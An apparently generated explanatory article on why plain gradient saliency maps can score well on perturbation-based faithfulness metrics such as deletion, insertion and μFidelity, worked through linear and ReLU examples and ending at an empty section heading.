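# Why plain gradient saliency can score well on perturbation-based faithfulness metrics, and what that says about metric bias

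## What is a gradient saliency map, and how do perturbation tests grade it?

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class. An *attribution map* is a list of numbers, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature mattered to one of those scores. The features can be pixels, words or the columns of a table; for images, people usually display the map as a heatmap. The *plain gradient*, also called vanilla gradient or saliency, is one of the oldest of these maps and one of the fastest to compute. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and treats the pixels with the largest derivatives as important.

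Plain gradient maps look noisy, often like speckle across the whole picture, and researchers have spent more than a decade designing replacements. The replacements don't always score higher in tests. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) compared twelve variants of attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the plain gradient had the highest score on one test for one network, MobileNetV2. The test blanks out random fifths of the image and checks whether the drop in the model's output tracks the map's values. The plain gradient scored 0.172 and the runner-up 0.157. That difference is well within the error bars, so a tie is the fairer reading, but even a tie is odd after so much work on replacements.

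### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a case where importance is easy to read off. Suppose the score for class $c$ is a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. Then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

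$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes all of $w$. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value. They interpreted a high value as a sign that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

The score $S_c$ is the raw class score, or *logit*, not the softmax probability $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_{k} e^{S_k}$. Simonyan and colleagues explained this choice when describing a companion technique that synthesises a typical image of a class. They wanted to look at one class alone, and a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the other classes' scores.

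Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes its sign, which changes how pixels rank. If one pixel has a derivative of −5 and another has +1, the absolute version ranks the first pixel higher, while the signed version ranks it lower because brightening it lowers the score. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two versions clearly. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes saliency as the absolute gradient but gives the formula without the absolute value, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists both versions under one name. Keeping the sign still doesn't show whether a region, as it stands, is evidence for or against the prediction. As *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out, the sign gives the direction in which a colour would have to change to raise the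 score.

### The rival methods

Write $f$ for the output under study and $x$ for the input, with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. Several rivals start from the same derivatives. *Gradient-times-input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, $x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, originally to get sharper maps. *Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), also needs a reference input $x'$, often a black image. It averages the derivative along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance covered:

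$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \bar{g}_i \cdot (x_i - x'_i), \qquad \bar{g}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

These scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide the whole change in output among the features.

To reduce noise in the map, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Novello and colleagues used 80 copies. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients instead of their mean, and SquareGrad takes the mean of their squares. Grad-CAM weights each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the maps together, drops negative values and stretches the coarse result (7 × 7 cells for the ResNet50 network) to the size of the image. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, passes the output score backwards layer by layer under a rule that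 keeps the total constant.

Other methods need only the model's outputs. *Occlusion*, which Sarpong and Commey trace to Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slides a blank patch across the image and records how far the output falls at each position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies thousands of random masks to the image and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masks that left it visible. *LIME* blanks out random combinations of image segments and fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to combinations that resemble the original image. The linear model's coefficients form the map. *SHAP* uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which scores a feature by the average change in output when it is added to the features already present, taken over every possible order of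 adding them. The exact calculation takes on the order of $2^d$ model evaluations for $d$ features, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP use a sample.

### Faithfulness without an answer key

A map is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computes and *plausible* if it looks sensible to a person. A map can easily be one without the other, and early evaluations mostly measured plausibility. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where they got 46.4% error against the winner's 29.9%. That is respectable for a network that had never seen a box in training, but it measures agreement with boxes that people drew. Petsiuk and colleagues give the standard objection that a network may label a picture "car" partly because of the road, and a map that correctly highlights the road would lose marks. Fel makes the same point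 with a network that recognises cats by the grass around them.

Even with every weight available, we can't check a saliency map against a single correct answer, because "how much did this feature matter" has no single meaning, even for a function we can write down. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients with the reference $(0,0)$ gives each feature ½. With the reference $(1,0)$ it gives $(0, 1)$, since only the second feature changed. The plain gradient is $(1, 1)$. Setting either feature to zero on its own reduces the output to zero, so by that standard each feature deserves full credit, and the credits add up to twice the output. These calculations are all correct but rely on different comparisons, and knowing the function perfectly doesn't settle which comparison to make.

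Researchers therefore check maps indirectly. If the pixels ranked highest in a map matter most to the model, destroying them should ruin the prediction faster than destroying other pixels. A *perturbation test* is any metric that changes the inputs in the order, or by the amounts, given by the map and measures the effect on the output. It requires the model and the map, but no human annotation.

### Deletion and insertion

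The first tests of this kind ran on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Researchers inverted pixels one after another, and *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) derives the name "pixel flipping" from this. Inverting a pixel makes less sense in a colour photograph, so Samek and colleagues generalised the procedure. Their version sorts the regions of an image from most to least relevant, $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$, and destroys them in that order:

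$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

The function $g$ overwrites a 9 × 9 block of pixels with random values. The score is the average drop in output over all steps, which Samek and colleagues call the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over images (5,040 from each of three datasets), and a higher value is better. The researchers stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the top of the ranking and not the order of the irrelevant blocks below it.

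Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test the form that most later work uses. The *deletion score* comes out of the following steps:

1. Record the model's probability for the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the $N$ highest-ranked remaining pixels to zero, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until the whole image is zero.
4. Plot probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

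A low area is good. With $p_k$ for the probability after step $k$ of $K$ equal steps, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_{k-1} + p_k}{2}$$

Suppose a toy image is deleted in four steps, with the pixels removed in the order a saliency map ranks them. With one map, the probabilities run 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0, and the deletion score is 0.225. With another map, which ranks the same pixels in a worse order, they run 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.3, 0, and the score is 0.575. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0, so the difference in score comes entirely from the order of removal.

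The *insertion score* instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked down, and takes the area under the resulting curve, so a higher value is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to compare RISE with occlusion, LIME and Grad-CAM, but not with the plain gradient. RISE did best on both scores. On ResNet50, for example, its deletion score was 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

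Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Multiply every score in a map by ten, and nothing changes. The test on which the plain gradient did so well in the comparison by Novello and colleagues, *μFidelity*, uses the scores themselves. It draws random subsets $u$ of a fixed size, sets their features to a replacement value $x_0$, and computes the correlation between the summed scores of each subset and the fall in output:

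$$\mu\mathrm{Fidelity} = \mathrm{Corr}_{u} \left( \sum_{i \in u} \phi_i, \; f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_i = x_0,\, i \in u]}\big) \right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the map's score for feature $i$.

All of these tests leave many choices to whoever runs them, including the *replacement value*, which is what a removed feature is set to. Petsiuk and colleagues used zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion. They avoided blurring for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the blur barely hurts it. They avoided a flat canvas for insertion because restoring pixels onto one can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch of image on a plain background may look like a balloon. Novello and colleagues used black for both tests, so the two groups' insertion scores don't measure quite the same thing. Any of these choices can also produce out-of-distribution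 inputs, meaning images unlike anything in the training data.

Perturbation tests also differ in step size and stopping point. They can remove single pixels, a few hundred pixels at a time, or square blocks, and they can stop early, as Samek and colleagues did, or continue until nothing is left. The map and the grade can also be based on different outputs. Novello and colleagues computed their gradient maps from logits but graded them on probabilities after the softmax. A probability can fall because a competing class's logit rose, even if the original class's logit did not change, so the map and the grade refer to slightly different quantities. Finally, the choice between signed and absolute gradients determines whether a pixel with a large negative derivative is perturbed first or last.

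### Local sensitivity and removal effect

A derivative and a deletion are different kinds of change. *Local sensitivity* is how much the output moves when a feature changes slightly. *Removal effect* is how much the output moves when something else replaces the feature altogether. For a single feature with replacement value $b_i$:

$$\text{local sensitivity} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{removal effect} = f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_i = b_i]}\big)$$

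The gradient is the slope of the model's output at the original input, while a perturbation test measures the difference in output between that input and an altered one, which may be far away.

A feature's derivative can be small when its removal effect is large, and vice versa. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises steeply from zero and then levels off. At $x = 1$ the slope is about 0.034, so a plain gradient makes the feature look nearly irrelevant, yet setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 0.993, almost its full value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues against plain gradients using a similar function that goes completely flat. Conversely, a black pixel may have a huge derivative, but if the replacement value is also black, its removal effect is exactly zero because the input doesn't change.

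In a linear model, the local sensitivity of feature $i$ is its weight $w_i$, and its removal effect is $w_i (x_i - b_i)$. In a small regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave each of three features with linear effects a score close to one for every data point, although such a feature's contribution to a prediction depends on its value. The paper concludes that neither method is suitable for attributing individual predictions.

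Other authors draw the same line under other names. Ancona and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), call the plain gradient a "local" attribution method and call methods that measure a feature's effect against a reference "global". They think the global kind is usually what people want from an explanation. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of neural networks in geoscience, separates "sensitivity" from "attribution" and treats both as legitimate meanings of importance. Yeh and colleagues, in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), go a step further and recommend comparing local explanations only with local ones, and global with global. (One name is a trap. The axiom called Sensitivity(a) in the Integrated Gradients paper requires a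 non-zero score for any feature whose replacement, on its own, changes the prediction. That is a condition about removal, and the plain gradient violates it.)

Deletion and insertion measure the effect of removing growing sets of features, rather than one feature at a time. The plain gradient measures local sensitivity and doesn't depend on the replacement value, so the map is the same whether the removed pixels turn black, blurred or random. Samek and colleagues gave a similar reason for expecting gradients to do badly. A gradient identifies one very specific direction in which a tiny change lowers the score, while their test targets regions where almost any change would destroy the prediction.

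## Why does a gradient predict what happens when inputs are changed?

A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny input changes, but perturbation tests usually make large ones. The first-order Taylor expansion, which Simonyan and colleagues used to justify their saliency map, estimates the effect of a change of any size by multiplying each feature's gradient by the change in that feature and adding the results. If a test changes every feature by a similar amount, the estimate depends almost entirely on the gradient, and the plain gradient ranks the features nearly as well as any method could. If the test changes some features much more than others, the estimate also depends on the size of each change.

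### From slopes to changes in output

Write $g_i$ for the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ at the original input $x$, and $\delta_i$ for the amount by which a test changes feature $i$. The expansion gives

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx \sum_i g_i \, \delta_i$$

For a linear model this is exact. For a smooth non-linear model it gets better as the changes get smaller.

Suppose a test adds random noise to some set $S$ of features. The noise is independent from one feature to the next, averages zero, and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. It raises the output about as much as it lowers it, so the average change is roughly zero and the test has to measure the size of the change instead, for example by squaring it:

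$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2\Big] \approx \sigma^2 \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

Squaring the sum also produces cross terms such as $2 g_1 g_2 \delta_1 \delta_2$, but these average to zero because the noise is independent. Each noisy feature therefore adds $\sigma^2 g_i^2$ to the total. For every $k$, adding noise to the $k$ features with the largest $|g_i|$ disturbs the output most, so the absolute gradient gives the best order at every step of the test. The feature values $x_i$ don't appear in the formula, so multiplying by them can only make the ranking worse.

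The same ranking is best for an attacker who can change $k$ features by at most $\epsilon$ each, in whichever direction does the most harm. The output then moves by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the chosen $|g_i|$. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* names adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly to cause a wrong answer, as a practical use for local attributions.

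Replacement works differently. If the test sets feature $i$ to a value $b_i$, the change is $\delta_i = b_i - x_i$, and the output falls by

$$f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_i = b_i,\, i \in S]}\big) \approx \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, (x_i - b_i)$$

Now the distance from $x_i$ to $b_i$ matters as much as the slope. With $b_i = 0$, each term is $g_i x_i$, which is gradient-times-input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A follow-up, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), points out that gradient-times-input therefore has a built-in all-zeros reference, even though the user never chooses one.

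An input of zero isn't always black, however. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, so zero stood for the average training image. If a deletion test on such a network paints pixels black, gradient-times-input uses the wrong reference, and the matching map is $g_i$ times the pixel's difference from black. The plain gradient doesn't use a reference, so shifting the zero point of the pixel scale leaves it unchanged.

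### A linear model with three features

A small linear model shows how far the two rankings can diverge. Let

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3, \qquad x = (0.2,\; 2,\; 1)$$

The output is $0.6 + 2 - 2 = 0.6$. The gradient is $(3, 1, -2)$ at every input. Gradient-times-input is $(0.6, 2, -2)$. Feature 1 has the steepest slope but a small value, so it contributes little to the output.

Take a deletion test with zero replacement first. Removing a feature subtracts its contribution $w_i x_i$ from the output, where $w_i$ is the weight. The signed gradient removes the features in the order 1, 2, 3, and the output goes from 0.6 to 0, then −2.0, then 0. Signed gradient-times-input removes them in the order 2, 1, 3, and the output goes to −1.4, then −2.0, then 0. Adding up the outputs after each removal gives −2.0 for the gradient and −3.4 for gradient-times-input. Lower is better, so gradient-times-input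 wins. (Using the trapezoid rule instead of a plain sum wouldn't change the ranking, because every order starts at the same output and ends at the same output.)

If we instead leave the values in place and add zero-mean noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a single feature, the output variance is $9\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ or $4\sigma^2$ for features 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The absolute gradient correctly ranks the features 1, 3, 2. The absolute value of gradient-times-input is $(0.6, 2, 2)$, which ranks feature 1 last even though the output is most sensitive to it.

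The table shows both tests for each map. The noise column adds up the output's variance with one, two and three noisy features, so a larger number means the map ranks the sensitive features earlier.

| Map | Order | Summed deletion curve, zero replacement (lower is better) | Summed output variance under noise, in units of σ² (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, signed | 2, 1, 3 | −3.4 | 25 |
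| Gradient, signed | 1, 2, 3 | −2.0 | 33 |
| Gradient-times-input, absolute (features 2 and 3 tie) | 2, 3, 1 | −0.8 | 20 |
| Gradient, absolute | 1, 3, 2 | 2.0 | 36 |

No other order beats −3.4 on deletion or 36 under noise. On the same model and input, the absolute gradient is the best map in the noise test and the worst of these four in the deletion test. Much of its poor deletion score comes from discarding the gradient's sign. Feature 3 has a negative weight, so removing it raises the output, but the absolute gradient ranks it second for removal.

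Removing features in gradient-times-input order gives the lowest possible output at every step of the deletion test, as well as the lowest total. After $k$ removals the output is 0.6 minus the contributions removed so far, which is lowest when those are the $k$ largest contributions. Many deletion tests record a probability instead of a raw score. The same order also gives the lowest probability at each step if the probability is an increasing function of the score, as it is when a two-class model applies a sigmoid. The argument doesn't carry over to a softmax over many classes, where the probability also depends on how the removals change the other classes' scores.

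The insertion score, where higher is better, gives the same ranking here. Restoring features to an all-zero input in signed gradient-times-input order produces outputs of 2, 2.6 and 0.6, which add up to 5.2. The signed gradient order totals 3.8.

μFidelity, which correlates the map's summed scores with the fall in output, also favours gradient-times-input when the replacement value is zero. Its scores add up to exactly the fall in output for any subset of features, so the correlation is 1. With subsets of one feature, the signed gradient gets 0.72 and the absolute gradient gets −0.34. A linear model therefore offers no explanation for the plain gradient's strong result on this metric in the comparison by Novello and colleagues, which used black as the replacement value, unless the distances from the replacement value happened to be fairly even.

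The two maps in the table measure different things about this model, so the table doesn't show that one is right and the other wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, where the investor has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The second has a slope almost ten times as large, so the next dollar should go there. But the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. An investor could reasonably want to know either the slopes or the contributions.

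### When the two rankings agree

The rankings differ in the example because the features are at very different distances from zero. If $|x_i - b_i|$ is the same for every feature, then $|g_i (x_i - b_i)|$ is $|g_i|$ times a constant, and the two maps give the same ranking by magnitude.

The distances between features and their replacement values are rarely all equal, but they only need to be similar for the gradients to predict most of the order. If the largest distance is $r$ times the smallest, any two features whose absolute gradients differ by more than a factor of $r$ keep their order when each gradient is multiplied by its distance. This covers most pairs if the gradients in an image vary a hundredfold and the distances only twofold. In a photograph with black as the replacement value, the dark pixels make $r$ very large, and the pixels with the largest gradients, which are removed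 first, can be ones that the test barely changes.

Some kinds of data come close to the ideal case. In the pixel-flipping tests on handwritten digits, inverting either a black or a white pixel changed its value by the full range, so the size of the expected effect is $|g_i|$ for every pixel. DNA models usually take four inputs for each position in a sequence, one per letter, with the input for the letter that is present set to 1 and the other three set to 0. Gradient-times-input then equals the gradient for the letter present, as Shrikumar and colleagues note in *Not Just A Black Box*. If a test zeroes only the inputs for letters that are present, the two maps agree exactly, including in sign.

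The gradient can match the effects of removal in size but not in sign. If the replacement values in the three-feature example are $b = (1.2, 1, 0)$ instead of zeros, every feature is exactly 1 away from its replacement, but feature 1 must rise to reach it while the other two must fall. The effects of removal, measured as drops in the output, are $(-3, 1, -2)$. Their sizes match the absolute gradient exactly. But a deletion test gives better scores when the output falls, so the best order is 2, 3, 1, with a sum of 5.8. The signed gradient still ranks feature 1 first, and removing it raises the output by 3, so the sum is 10.8.

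### Two propositions about linear models

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) try to prove that the choice of replacement value determines which attribution method scores best. They use a linear model and define the deletion score as the sum of the outputs after each removal, as in the example above. They also report experiments on image models in which the deletion ranking changed with the replacement value.

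Their argument starts from the fact that many attribution methods reduce to one of two formulas when the model is linear. The plain gradient is the weight vector $w$, and so is SmoothGrad, because averaging a constant gradient changes nothing. Gradient-times-input, occlusion with a zero patch, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference all give $w_i x_i$. (The derivation by Picard and colleagues has an extra factor of ½ for Integrated Gradients, which can't be right, because the scores have to add up to the whole change in output. It doesn't affect the ranking.) RISE gives half of $w_i x_i$ plus the same constant for every feature.

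LIME also belongs in the $w_i x_i$ group. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) proved in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that for a linear model, given enough random samples, the LIME coefficient of an image segment is the sum of $w_i (x_i - b_i)$ over its pixels. They checked the result on a handwritten digit, using a linear model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner and a replacement value $b_i$ of zero. One segment had large weights but only black pixels, and LIME gave it a coefficient of zero, as the formula predicts. A plain gradient map would have ranked that segment near the top.

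Picard and colleagues state that when the test sets removed features to zero, gradient-times-input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the lowest possible deletion score. The plain gradient is not among these methods. Their statement is correct and agrees with the three-feature example. The result is also useful for deep networks, because the last layer of a classifier is normally linear. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) study explanations whose features are "concepts", meaning directions in a network's internal activations, rather than pixels. They show that when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, the same four methods reach the best theoretically possible scores on deletion, insertion and μFidelity.

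In the proposition for added noise, the test adds a random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each feature it perturbs. Picard and colleagues state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad then achieve the lowest deletion score, because the best order for perturbing features is from the largest weight to the smallest.

The three-feature example contradicts this. The noise averages ½, so perturbing feature $i$ changes the expected output by $\tfrac{1}{2} w_i$. Perturbing in descending order of weight (1, 2, 3) gives expected outputs of 2.1, 2.6 and 1.6, which add up to 6.3. Ascending order (3, 2, 1) gives −0.4, 0.1 and 1.6, which add up to 1.3. Lower is better, so the order recommended in the proposition gets the worst score of any order. Ordering by absolute gradient scores 4.8, which is also worse than ascending order.

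When the noise has a positive mean, adding it to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output on average, but the deletion metric gives a better score when the output falls.

The mistake in the proof is easy to miss because the same steps lead to a correct result for zero replacement. In that case the deletion score of a model with $d$ features is a constant *minus* a weighted sum of contributions,

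$$\text{constant} - \sum_{i=1}^{d} (d - i + 1)\, w_{u_i} x_{u_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th feature removed. The proof drops the minus sign. It then applies the rearrangement inequality, which says that a sum of products is smallest when the largest numbers in one list pair up with the smallest in the other. Applied to the sum as written without its minus sign, the inequality calls for ascending order, but the proof concludes descending. The two slips cancel. With added noise, the true expression has a plus sign from the start, so there is no lost minus to cancel the misapplied inequality, and the order comes out backwards.

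Picard and colleagues add a corollary that the best order for deletion is also the best for insertion. The corollary holds, but for added noise the best order is again the reverse of the one they give. When insertion starts with noise on every feature and restores the original values, the total is 0.3 in descending order and 5.3 in ascending order (higher is better).

Two changes to the test would make the proposition true. One is to subtract the noise instead of adding it. Descending weights then give −2.7 in the example and ascending weights give 2.3, so the signed gradient does better. But this result holds only for tests that lower feature values. The opposite order would do better in a test that raised them.

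The other repair, which is more useful, is to centre the noise on zero and measure the size of the change:

If a test adds independent zero-mean noise of equal variance to a linear model's features, perturbing them in descending order of weight magnitude $|w_i|$ maximizes the expected squared change in output at every step.

The same is true of the expected absolute change, provided that the noise for every feature comes from one distribution that is symmetric about zero. If the noise has zero mean but the change is neither squared nor made absolute, the expected output of the example stays at 0.6 whichever features are noisy, so every order ties. If the change is squared but the noise is not centred on zero, ranking by absolute gradient can fail. With noise between 0 and 1 on features 1 and 3, the top two by absolute gradient, the expected squared change is 1.33. With the same noise on features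 1 and 2 it is 4.83, because the average shifts in those two features push the output the same way instead of partly cancelling. The noise must also be independent across features, because if a single random number shifted them all together, the signed weights would be added before squaring and could cancel.

So the broader argument of Picard and colleagues still holds after the correction. Even for a linear model, one kind of perturbation favours gradient-times-input and its relatives, and another favours the plain gradient. But the plain gradient wins on a test of how much the output moves in either direction, not on the usual deletion score computed with noise, and the map has to be the absolute gradient. Yeh and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind that also covers non-linear models.

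### Adding noise and replacing with noise

The proposition also differs from the image experiments in how it perturbs features. It adds noise to a feature's original value, whereas Picard and colleagues replaced pixels with noise, which removed the original value. For a linear model, we can work out which map each test favours.

Suppose the replacement value is random with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected fall in output from replacing feature $i$ is

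$$g_i (x_i - \mu)$$

and the expected squared change is

$$g_i^2 \big[(x_i - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2\big]$$

A deletion score measures the fall in output, and for a linear model the average fall doesn't depend on the variance of the noise. Replacing a pixel with uniform noise between 0 and 1 therefore has the same average effect as painting it mid-grey, so the best map is the gradient times the pixel's difference from mid-grey. Picard and colleagues also used noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For that noise, the best map on a deletion test is gradient-times-input, as it is for zero replacement.

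If the test measured squared changes instead, the plain gradient would be close to optimal in both cases. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and uniform noise, the root-mean-square distance moved ranges from 0.29 for a mid-grey pixel to 0.58 for a black or white one. These distances differ by at most a factor of 2, so any two pixels whose absolute gradients differ by more than that keep their order. For the normal noise, the factor is only about 1.4. The distances vary less with noise than with a fixed colour because noise moves even a pixel that matches the average replacement.

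The linear theory predicts an advantage for the absolute gradient when the metric counts both increases and decreases in the model's output. Deletion counts only decreases, so if a plain gradient does well on an image deletion test with random replacement, the theory explains the result only in part. A full explanation has to include something that a linear model leaves out.

### Where the approximation fails

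Everything so far depends on the slope staying the same between the original value and the perturbed one. For a single feature we can say exactly how much this matters. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows for zero replacement, a removal effect is also a slope multiplied by a distance:

$$f(x) - f\big(x_{[x_i = b_i]}\big) = (x_i - b_i) \times \big(\text{average of } \partial f / \partial x_i \text{ as feature } i \text{ goes from } b_i \text{ to } x_i\big)$$

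The gradient is the slope at one end of the path from the original input to the changed one. It predicts the change in output well when it is close to the average slope along that path, but in a deep network it may not be.

The standard counterexample uses a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the commonest non-linear part of modern networks. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* with a small network equivalent to

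$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

For non-negative inputs, the output equals $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then *saturates*, or stays at 1. At $(1, 1)$ the sum is 2, so the output is 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. The Taylor approximation therefore predicts that the output won't change whichever inputs we remove. This is correct if we set only one input to zero, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. But setting both to zero reduces the output to 0.

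Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, also gives both inputs a score of zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives each input ½ because it averages the slope along the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses a one-input version of this flat function, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where occlusion detects the effect. The two-input version is harder because each input makes up for the loss of the other.

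With two equally important features there is no wrong order, so to see the effect on a deletion score, add a third feature that barely matters:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) + 0.1\,x_3, \qquad x = (1, 1, 1)$$

The output is 1.1 before any feature is removed. The plain gradient and gradient-times-input are both $(0, 0, 0.1)$, so they rank the trivial feature first. Removing features in that order changes the output to 1.0, 1.0 and then 0, for a sum of 2.0. Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0.1)$, so the two important features are removed first. The output is then 1.1, 0.1 and 0, for a sum of 1.2.

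*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar effect in a trained network, a convolutional network with sigmoid units. The test removes pixels from a handwritten digit one at a time. At first, the output changes faster when pixels are removed in the order occlusion ranks them than in the order Integrated Gradients does. After about 20 removals, the Integrated Gradients order has changed the output more. The paper attributes this to some white pixels in the centre that matter little individually, because the others make up for them, but a lot as a group.

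Saturation makes the gradient's prediction too small, but a threshold can also make it too large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU that switches on only above 10, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient-times-input predicts a fall of 10.1 when the input is set to zero, but the output actually falls by only 0.1. At $x = 9.9$ the slope is 0, so a small step across the threshold changes the predicted fall from 0 to more than 10.

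Interactions between features also make the gradient's prediction inaccurate, even where each feature alone behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe how the features combine. In the product example from Sarpong and Commey, $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of zeroing either input alone, but it predicts a fall of 2 for zeroing both, when the output falls by only 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves more generally that, unless the model behaves linearly, neither occlusion nor any of the gradient-based methods it analyses gives scores that add up to the effect of removing *every* possible subset of features.

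### How nearly linear are real networks?

A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so the gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation exactly until the perturbation pushes some unit across its threshold. How soon that happens depends on the network and has to be measured. The same paper reports that all the methods it compared gave equivalent results on a very shallow network trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. That network behaved almost like a linear model in which each word contributes independently of its context.

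Larger image networks are further from linear. Garreau and Mardaoui plot the output of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, along the straight line from a photograph to its replacement image. The output changes unevenly, and it can barely change at the start if the network is very confident. They conclude that the gradient at either end gives a poor linear approximation.

In a linear model, LIME gives each image segment the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients, so the two methods should pick the same segments. Garreau and Mardaoui also tested how far this holds in neural networks by comparing the top five segments from each method on 1,000 images per network. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index (the number of segments both methods picked, divided by the number at least one picked). On small 32 × 32 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.81 with four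 layers and 0.71 with twelve. On ImageNet-type photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for Inception V3, where random picks would give about 0.05. This suggests that results for linear models are a good guide to shallow networks but only a loose one to the image classifiers in most benchmarks. The evidence about how well a gradient predicts removals is indirect, because neither method is the plain gradient and the networks differ in more than depth.

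Gradient-based saliency can miss a feature that the task depends on. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. On an example that the network classified correctly, gradient-times-input missed the GATA pattern, while DeepLIFT, the paper's proposed method, highlighted both. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, so it can assign a contribution even where the gradient is zero. This is one example chosen by the method's inventors, but we would expect a missed pattern if part of the network had saturated.

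The gradient is still accurate for small changes. If we add independent normal noise to both inputs in the earlier example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, the output changes only if the sum of the inputs falls by more than 1. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per input, this practically never happens, so the zero gradient predicts the output accurately. With a standard deviation of 1, it happens about a quarter of the time.

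## Does every perturbation test have its own best explanation method?

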